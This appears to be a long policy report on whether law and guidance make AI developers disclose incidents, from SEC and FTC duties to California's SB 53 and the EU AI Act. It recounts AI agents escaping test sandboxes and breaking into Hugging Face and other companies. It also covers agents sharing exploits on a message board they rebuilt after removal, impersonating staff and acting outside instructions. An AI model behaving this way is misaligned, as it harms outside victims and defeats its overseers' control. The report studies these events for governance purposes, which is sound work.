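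In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the four-day disclosure requirement, arguing among other things that early publicity helps attackers. The requirement was still in force in mid-September 2026, when *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) listed it among the existing duties that could cover an AI incident.

### Whether the 2011 guidance told investors anything

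After the guidance, warnings about cyberattacks became common in annual reports, but companies still disclosed little about actual attacks. In 2013, Bloomberg found that all of the 27 largest US companies that had reported cyberattacks denied any major financial loss. At the time, US officials were saying that hackers were stealing corporate secrets worth billions. Both claims could be true if the losses fell on other companies or were hard to measure, but investors had no way to check.

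*SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) tested whether the warnings in companies' annual reports predicted the incidents they later reported, both before and after the guidance. Before the guidance, a company that warned of cyber risk was more likely to report an incident later. Afterward, the mere presence of a warning no longer helped to predict one. One would expect this if low-risk companies had started adding warnings because the SEC had asked for them.

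The wording of the warnings still carried some information. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, studied the annual reports of listed US companies from 2007 to 2018. They scored each company by how closely its discussion of cyber risk resembled what other companies had written before hackers attacked them. Companies with high scores were more likely to be attacked later. Their shares also returned up to 8.3% more per year, which the researchers interpret as the extra return investors demand for holding riskier shares. Extracting this information took a computer model and thousands of filings.

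Neither study tests whether companies disclosed attacks they could have hidden. Amir, Levi and Livne's comparison of share prices comes closer. Most of the attacks it covers date from after the 2011 guidance, so listed companies were evidently still withholding some attacks.

If companies can satisfy guidance with either a general warning or an incident report, careful lawyers will recommend the warning. Warning that hackers might attack has almost no downside and gives the company a partial defense if investors sue after an attack, whereas admitting that hackers did attack can cause the lawsuit.

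The binding rule produced more reports, but disclosures remained vague. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 filings about cyber incidents by 48 companies in roughly the rule's first eleven months. Fewer than a tenth described a material impact. Part of the reason is that companies must file within days, often before they know the extent of the damage.

### What the rule would mean for AI developers that list their shares

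The SEC's rule will soon matter more for AI. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

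A listed developer would have to disclose some AI security incidents quickly. If hackers stole the file containing its best model, the company would have lost control of perhaps its most valuable asset, and it would be hard to argue that investors would not care. It is less clear whether the developer would have to disclose control incidents. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. When a developer's agent breaks into someone else's servers, it endangers the victim's systems, so the developer's duty to file would depend on whether the agent had also compromised systems that the developer owns or uses.

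The size of these companies also weakens the rule, because an incident that costs $1 billion takes only 0.05% off the value of a $2 trillion company. But the SEC does not want companies to judge materiality by money alone. Damage to reputation or the prospect of an investigation can make an incident material even if it costs little. Anthropic might find it harder than most companies to dismiss such an incident as immaterial, because it has told customers and investors that it takes safety unusually seriously.

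Google and Meta provide an early test, since both have been publicly traded for years. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months after Gemini hacked three companies, so it cannot have made a public filing about the hacks in that time. It may not have broken the rule, because its lawyers could reasonably have decided that the hacks were immaterial to a company of Google's size, or that Google's own systems were never at risk. But its silence suggests that being publicly traded will not lead companies to disclose most control incidents.

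A stock market listing would add a different kind of pressure through the prospectus and the annual report. If a developer wrote that its agents *could* break into outside systems when they had already done so, it would repeat Pearson's mistake. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But SEC filings are written for investors, and a company may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, even though a victim or another developer might need them.

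### The Federal Trade Commission's warnings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, used guidance more bluntly. In December 2021, researchers revealed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record events. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine. In January 2022, the FTC told companies to fix it and said it would use its "full legal authority" against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. It reminded them of Equifax, a credit bureau that had failed to fix a known flaw, exposed the data of 147 million people and agreed to pay up to $700 million.

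In May 2022, FTC staff argued in a similar statement that hiding a breach can itself cause harm, because it keeps people from changing their passwords or watching for fraud. They said it can therefore count as an unfair practice under the FTC Act, even where no breach-notification law applies, and called this a "de facto breach disclosure requirement". The FTC had already acted in such cases, including one against CafePress, an online store that had failed to tell customers promptly about a breach.

 

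Neither statement gave the FTC any new power or bound a court, but both were credible because the FTC could sue under a law it already enforced. Merken and Scarcella note that the same law could apply to an AI company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. If an AI assistant leaked customers' private conversations and its maker kept quiet, the FTC staff's argument would apply almost unchanged. It would apply poorly to the wiki incident, because no consumer needed a warning to protect themselves. The argument is also about telling the people affected, so it gives companies no reason to share technical lessons with other developers.

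### What the October 2026 practices ask for

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October have no comparable enforcement power behind them. They are arranged in five stages, from preparation to reporting. Practices 8 to 10 cover notifying affected parties, government and the public. Hoefer reports that the document creates channels for notifying all three agencies, which accept information about near misses as well as incidents.

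The agencies also want companies to gather the information that a useful report needs. Hoefer lists the steps: preserve the evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Companies should strengthen their controls before they let the agents resume work. A developer that took these steps after the first visa application in May might have prevented the 19 that followed in August.

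Several other recommendations deal with detection, because slow detection accounted for much of the delay in the 2026 cases. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly that, because their agents produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. That could affect disclosure, since an executive who approved a restart cannot easily claim ignorance of the incident.

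In return, companies get a known contact, a shared vocabulary and perhaps useful warnings based on other companies' reports. Voluntary guidance cannot give them immunity from lawsuits, and Hoefer points out that a candid report could show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. An existing law protects companies from liability when they share certain cyber-threat data. However, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the law remains in force only under a stopgap measure that expires on December 11.

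The practices have gaps even for a company that wants to follow them. They have each company set its own criteria for scoring incident severity, and leave a common scale to future work. Two developers could therefore rate the same escape differently, and one might notify the government while the other did not. The practices are written mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. They deal with control incidents, so the accounting firm with the hijacked assistant would need other guidance.

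The NSA's press release makes the definition of a control incident less clear. It describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), but the practices also count incidents that affect nobody outside the company. If a developer's agent disabled its monitoring during an internal test, that would be a control incident under the practices but might not be one under the press release. The press release also "strongly" encourages all organizations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices, a much larger group than the practices are mainly written for.

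Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Practice 8 addresses victims, but they have no right to insist that developers follow it. If a developer decides not to contact a hacked company, the company may never learn whose agent was in its network.

### The White House accord and the demand for disclosure

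On September 29, two weeks before the agencies published their practices, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge that President Trump called "morally binding". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes its main elements: internal controls on what models can do, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. She mentions no commitment to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

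The accord could still affect reporting indirectly. An auditor and a board committee may also learn about an incident, which makes it harder for a few executives to keep it quiet. But their findings go to the company's board, which has the same financial reasons for silence as the managers. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Companies that agreed with Sacks would have little reason to prepare for a binding rule.

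Ten days later, the White House took a stricter position. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the requirement. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

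Despite its wording, the demand does not appear to be legally binding. A White House task force needs a statute to impose a general duty on private companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. The government can still press developers, because it buys their products and can criticize them in public. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company might well take that seriously without knowing what the consequence would be. Uncertain threats tend to work better on companies that depend on the government's goodwill than on those that expect nobody to find out.

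The demand may also have discouraged developers from reporting incidents. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's disclosure had prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Headlines then named Anthropic, while any developer that had concealed a similar incident attracted no attention. If regulators respond to voluntary reports mainly by putting public pressure on the company that reported, they give other companies a reason not to report.

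Hoefer reports that the task force held its first formal meeting in mid-October and asked Emil Michael, a senior research official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report incidents. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end in mid-February 2027. Hoefer says the task force's scope is broad and includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Including jailbreaks could be a mistake, since people find them constantly and many cause no harm. Unless Michael's process sets a sensible threshold for reporting, officials may receive thousands of trivial reports while a developer is still deciding what to do about a serious incident.

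### When guidance is enough

Guidance works well when a company is willing to report and confusion is the main obstacle. The SEC staff's 2024 request about headings succeeded for this reason. A directory of contacts, a common severity scale and a short reporting form would probably help AI developers as much, and agencies could provide all three without new legislation.

Voluntary guidance can also be enough when somebody else is likely to reveal the incident anyway. In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of the research group Epoch AI for answers, and while there they attempted a database attack and impersonated staff. Both organizations published detailed reports on the same day in November, although no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical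 AI regulator*, attributes this to the certainty that the other side would publish. Both are small organizations whose reputations depend on openness about AI, so a large developer with more to lose might have behaved differently. But when somebody else is almost certain to reveal an incident, even a large company gains little by staying silent, and regulators can focus their guidance on making the report useful.

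Guidance is weakest for incidents that are serious, damaging to admit and easy to hide. The wiki incident seemed to be one of these until outsiders found it. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. A better form would not have persuaded a company to report such an incident if it hoped to keep it secret. An existing law with real penalties might have, if it clearly covered the incident, but most control incidents harm no consumers, expose no personal data and barely affect a giant company's share price.

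For those incidents, the October practices may be most useful as a draft for legislators, who could borrow the definitions of a control incident and a near miss. By then, companies will have had time to find out where those definitions are unclear. The SEC took almost twelve years to turn its staff's advice into a binding rule, and for much of that time companies mostly warned investors that something might go wrong.

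## Which AI incidents the law requires companies to report

A law that requires companies to report incidents has to set a reporting threshold, which defines the incidents it covers. If most serious incidents fall below the threshold, even very large penalties for concealment will produce few reports. American AI laws have this problem. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that no agent breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

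### What a threshold has to decide

A legislature can set the reporting threshold by the harm an incident caused or by the risk it revealed. Suppose a thief copies a developer's best model and does nothing with it for a year. Under a harm test, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until the thief uses the model and hurts someone, when a warning is much less useful. Under a risk test, the developer must report it at once, but somebody has to judge how much risk the theft created. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting in other industries generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. This may be because harm is easier to prove than risk.

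The law also has to specify when in a model's life the duty to report begins. Product safety law usually applies once a company sells something. But AI developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A duty that began on release would not cover many of the 2026 escapes, which happened during tests.

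Lawmakers must also decide whether to cover attacks on AI systems, the systems' own actions, or both. If the law covers only one, a company has to identify the cause of an incident before it knows whether it must report. The accounting firm in the earlier example might need weeks to work out whether the assistant sent out the tax returns because of a hidden instruction or its own error. A test based on the result, such as "client files left the firm without authorization", would avoid that delay.

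In practice, the company is the first to decide whether an incident meets the reporting threshold, and it has an interest in reading that threshold narrowly. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation partly corrects for this by requiring companies to report a breach of personal data unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A company in doubt therefore has to report, whereas under the American AI laws it can argue that it was not required to.

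### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. It is any one of these events:

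- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

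A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

These are very high thresholds. The theft of a developer's best model is not reportable by itself. If an agent escaped and stole $900 million from a bank without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the theft also met the deception test. Arnold and Llerena object that a government would hear about mass casualties anyway, so it would learn little from reports limited to such events. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

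SB 53 covers unreleased models. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Because the report must also explain why the incident qualifies, a developer that reports a borderline case of deception has to state that its own model has shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which its lawyers will be reluctant to put in writing.

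New York nearly adopted a broader law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Developers would have had to report such an event if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. They would still have had to judge risk, but the requirement could apply even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators on changes that brought the law closer to California's. The changes gave developers a single definition across the states but removed most of the early warning that New York would have received.

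The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, and for requiring disclosure instead of technical standards or approval before release. This is a reasonable defense of the law's light duties but a weaker one of its reporting threshold, because a state can't tell which risks are real if companies need not report the events that demonstrate them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks, and that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

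The laws also exempt most companies that use AI. The accounting firm did not train a frontier model, so it would not have to report the incident under SB 53, although ordinary data-breach law would probably apply to the lost tax returns. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent incident reporting that also covers smaller, openly available models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. But a legal duty on everyone who runs an open model would be very hard to enforce, so voluntary reporting may be the practical option for these users.

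### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report "serious incidents". Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models that many products build on. These providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

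Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national authorities. In 2025, the European Commission said that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the first major amendment to the Act came into force around that time. The Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so companies should rely on the amended timetable instead of the 2025 announcement.

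Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49). DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both "serious and irreversible"
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

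This threshold is much lower than California's. One serious injury is enough, as is serious property damage far below $1 billion. The word "indirectly" broadens it further. If a doctor relied on an AI system's mistaken analysis and gave a patient the wrong treatment, the system's provider could have to report it. But like most of California's definition, it requires that harm has already occurred. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls the duty an early warning system for harmful patterns, but the reports can only help prevent later incidents.

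Several of the terms are vague, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized the Act for leaving many of them undefined. The draft guidance narrows one of them by making only significant, large-scale infringements of fundamental rights reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). An article in Tech Policy Press discusses harm that accumulates through many small events. In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a state-linked group split its work into tasks that each looked innocent, and no single task would clearly be reportable under the draft. However, the guidance covers high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains, and does not settle what the developer of a general-purpose model must report under Article 55.

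For those developers, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice, a reporting template and non-binding guidelines. All three list serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, although Article 3(49) does not mention them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta refused to in 2025. The code says that reporting a serious incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes a borderline report easier to file than under SB 53.

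The code also mentions near misses, but mostly as something to learn from. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found the term in three of the code's measures and nowhere in the Act. Those measures concern how companies identify risks, when they reassess their safety frameworks and when they update their reports on a model. A developer that follows the code should therefore track its near misses, though it need not report each one to the AI Office when it happens.

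### The Hugging Face incident under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their safeguards and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information that would help them with the test. OpenAI said two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

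The incident meets none of the three harm tests in California's definition, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the deception test, and Arnold and Llerena examine each part of it. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, without trying to hide it. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest part to show is a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' abilities were alarming, but a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than 50 deaths.

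Evidence that emerged in August makes deception look less likely. According to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's summary of a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, concealment was not the main reason monitoring failed. The agents' written reasoning sometimes showed that they recognized their actions as illegitimate, but OpenAI was running so many agents that nobody could pick out the relevant passages in time. The agents had also been sharing exploits on an improvised message board, and after OpenAI removed it, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. This undermined a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The statute requires deception, so an agent that openly defies its developer may not trigger a report.

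GovAI reported in September that, according to California officials, the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's AI law. But in November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same incident under a law against unfair business practices.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. It was required to do so only if the answers to two questions are both yes.

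One question is whether the break-in was a serious incident. It killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. It might count as "serious harm to property" if that phrase covers compromised servers and the cost of cleaning them up, but the Act leaves this unclear. The Commission's guidelines support reporting because they include cybersecurity breaches in the definition of a serious incident, but a court could decide that this stretches the definition too far.

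The other is whether the Act applied to the models during the test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Küsters concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model unreleased. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes. An escape has effects in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data on a system's performance, and OpenAI had not intended to test anything on Hugging Face.

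The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act works like a product law.

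Customers were evidently using one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, before the attack ended on July 13, which weakens the argument that the models were not on the market. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that by July 12 developers were complaining that the model had deleted their files. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI held the unreleased model chiefly responsible. If the duty to report applies to each model separately, OpenAI would have to know what GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the attack before it could tell whether it owed a report.

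Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the incident was reportable, because the break-in arguably led to none of the harms the definition lists. The AI Office has opened an investigation, which may produce the first official answer.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Unreleased models | Hugging Face incident |
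|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Take effect at the start of 2027 | Same definition of an incident as California | Happened before they took effect, and would probably have fallen below the threshold too |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Disputed | OpenAI notified the AI Office, but commentators disagree on whether it had to |
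| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on the amended timetable | Not covered | Outside the article, because the models were not high-risk systems on the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Covered, on the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |

OpenAI has not reported consistently under this uncertainty. It filed a report about the German wiki, where the case for a legal duty was even weaker. Hennis finds it hard to fit a dormant wiki full of agents' messages into any part of Article 3(49). But OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. According to Soares, the Act required OpenAI to report that incident. When a company has to guess where the threshold lies, what it reports may depend more on an incident's publicity than on its seriousness.

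### The case for near misses and internal testing

GovAI's September brief recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main example of what current rules don't guarantee is OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. The limited investigations that followed produced concrete lessons, but another developer might have kept a similar event secret without breaking any law.

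Other industries offer the best evidence on near misses. Wei and Heim examined nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each industry's reporting systems by features such as who reports, whether reporting is mandatory and how much harm an event must cause to be reportable. In one hospital study they cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a system limited to major harm would miss more than 99% of them. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

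A hospital's near misses often resemble its accidents, since a nurse who catches a wrong dose has found the same mistake that would have killed a patient. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI. An agent that reaches the internet and does nothing there may teach developers little about how an agent would behave inside a bank's systems. But developers can still fix the weakness that let it out before a more dangerous agent finds it. Wei and Heim also limited their recommendations to safety and rights incidents, leaving out attacks on AI systems, so their findings apply more directly to misbehaving agents than to stolen models.

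Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary, but GovAI wants to make near-miss reporting mandatory. Voluntary systems have a mixed record. Pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. A similar program for railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join as readily as aviation did, because the developers compete intensely and already withhold information about their models and data. In pharmaceuticals and medical devices, by contrast, manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the main federal database because the law requires them to.

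If developers had to report every failure in an internal test, they might run fewer tests, because tests are supposed to produce failures. When a developer checks whether a model will try to escape and the model tries and fails, the test has worked. Arnold and Llerena warn of this incentive where a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which no law sets a minimum standard. The law can exempt failures that the developer set out to provoke, as California's does for deception, but still require a report if anything leaves the test environment. The Hugging Face break-in would then be reportable even though OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking.

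### How much noise a lower threshold would bring

A low reporting threshold can overwhelm the authority with trivial reports. When Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy information commissioner, said that roughly a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to his staff, that their breach did not need reporting. The calls took up staff time, but a phone conversation was often enough to determine whether a breach needed reporting.

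The number of AI incident reports would depend mainly on which types of event the law covers. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Even if all of these happened within one year, that would be about three reports every two weeks. Ten developers with similar records would send around 800 a year, which a small office could read. Jailbreaks are far too common to report individually, so a legislature could require a report for each uncontained loss of control and either exclude jailbreaks or require only monthly totals for them.

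The count of 80 comes from a lawsuit, and OpenAI may have used its own definition of losing control. Better monitoring would find more incidents. As agents become more common, a threshold that produces 800 reports in one year could produce 8,000 in a later year.

Vague wording in the law also creates noise, because cautious companies report whatever might be covered, and it makes reporting easier to avoid for companies that want to. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers took advantage of unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed, answered questions in confusing language or said a problem was unrelated to safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem it had denied.

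Even a precise rule can leave a large gap. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, reasonably assuming that a thief could not read the data. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also stolen the key. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Complaints are only an indirect measure of what companies did, so the decline might reflect better security, but it suggests that one badly chosen exception can have a large effect.

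### A list of events or a test of severity

A legislature can require companies to report incidents above a certain severity, or it can list events they must report regardless of the outcome. The 20 unfinished visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted on the State Department's live site illustrate the difference.

Under a severity test using either the EU's or California's definition, Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report the applications, because they did no apparent harm. The company would also have had to assess the severity of each application separately, and the first one, in May, would have looked especially trivial.

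Under a list, whether Anthropic had to report would depend on the wording. If the list included "an agent breaks into an outside computer system", Anthropic would again not have to report, because the form was open to the public. If it included "an agent takes an uninstructed action on a live system outside its test environment", Anthropic would have had to report the first application as soon as it was discovered, without deciding how dangerous it was. But the same wording would cover an agent that posted a harmless question on a programming forum, so the authority would receive more reports that don't matter.

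American aviation rules combine the two approaches. An aircraft operator must immediately notify investigators of any accident, which the rules define by death, serious injury or substantial damage. It must also report certain listed events even when nobody is hurt, including an in-flight fire and the failure of a flight control system. Investigators want to know why a fire started even if the crew quickly put it out.

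An AI law could likewise keep a severity test for unforeseen kinds of harm and add a short list of reportable events: theft of a frontier model's weights, an agent's unauthorized access to an outside system, and an uninstructed action on a live system during a test. The severity of the event would then determine how much the company had to report and how soon. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a simple notice first, with details later or on request, and Wei and Heim suggest a phased report for severe incidents. For the visa applications, a notice of a few lines in May would probably have been enough.

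Any list of reportable incidents will go out of date. A drafter in 2024 might well have left out agents that use a public wiki to exchange messages, and some events that now seem remarkable will become routine. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to be able to revise the list by regulation, within limits set by the legislature. This would make developers' reporting duties less predictable, but if only the legislature can change the definition, a company could keep exploiting a gap for years after it becomes widely known.

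## Deadlines, penalties and the chance of being found out

When a law requires a company to report an incident by a certain date, the company has to decide by then whether to report it or break the law. Without a deadline, the company can keep putting off that decision. The lawyers wait for the investigators, the investigators want another week, and the incident stays secret although no one chose to hide it. OpenAI's month-long delay over the Medicare portal, which the company attributed to an unfinished investigation, may have been an example.

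A mandate also makes it easier for employees to push for a report. An engineer who wants the company to report voluntarily has to convince colleagues that doing so is worth the legal risk. If reporting is compulsory, the engineer only has to show that the law may cover the incident. Lawyers who would normally advise a client to say as little as possible can't advise it to break the law, and a manager who overrules them may have to explain why under oath. These pressures can work even when the fine is small, as long as people in the company think the incident might be discovered.

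The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of hours allowed. Suppose an engineer notices on Monday that an agent has sent odd requests to an outside server. By Thursday the logs show that a break-in is likely, and two weeks later the investigation confirms it. A 72-hour deadline would expire that Thursday if it ran from the first suspicion, on Sunday if from a reasonable belief, and two weeks after that Sunday if from confirmation. An early start produces reports that turn out to be wrong, but a late one lets the company postpone the deadline by taking longer to reach a conclusion.

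### Two decades of breach notification laws

The longest record of mandatory reporting in cybersecurity comes from US state laws that make companies tell people when someone has obtained their personal data. California passed the first in 2002. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, recounts how hackers broke into a state data center that held information about legislators, and the center's managers said nothing for two months. The bill then passed without a single vote against it and took effect in July 2003. By 2018 all fifty states had such a law, according to Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

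California's law led companies to report many breaches. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, attribute this to the low cost of reporting, since the people affected could seldom win compensation. Heavy fines did not drive reporting in most states. Arizona and Arkansas capped the penalty at $10,000 and Florida at $500,000, although many states set no maximum.

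The laws' effect on harm is harder to determine. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that a law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in consumers' identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends and economic conditions.

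That estimate is fairly imprecise. An earlier version of the study put the effect at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. People who have just heard about a new law may also complain more, which would hide part of the benefit, although Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper stories about identity theft. The FTC's figures also do not separate identity theft caused by company breaches from theft with other causes, such as a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the highest figure the researchers cite, a 6.1% fall in the total would require a fall of about 17% in breach-related theft. That is a large effect to expect from notification letters, especially as 44% of identity theft victims in one survey had ignored theirs. Stricter laws also did not reduce identity theft more than lenient ones.

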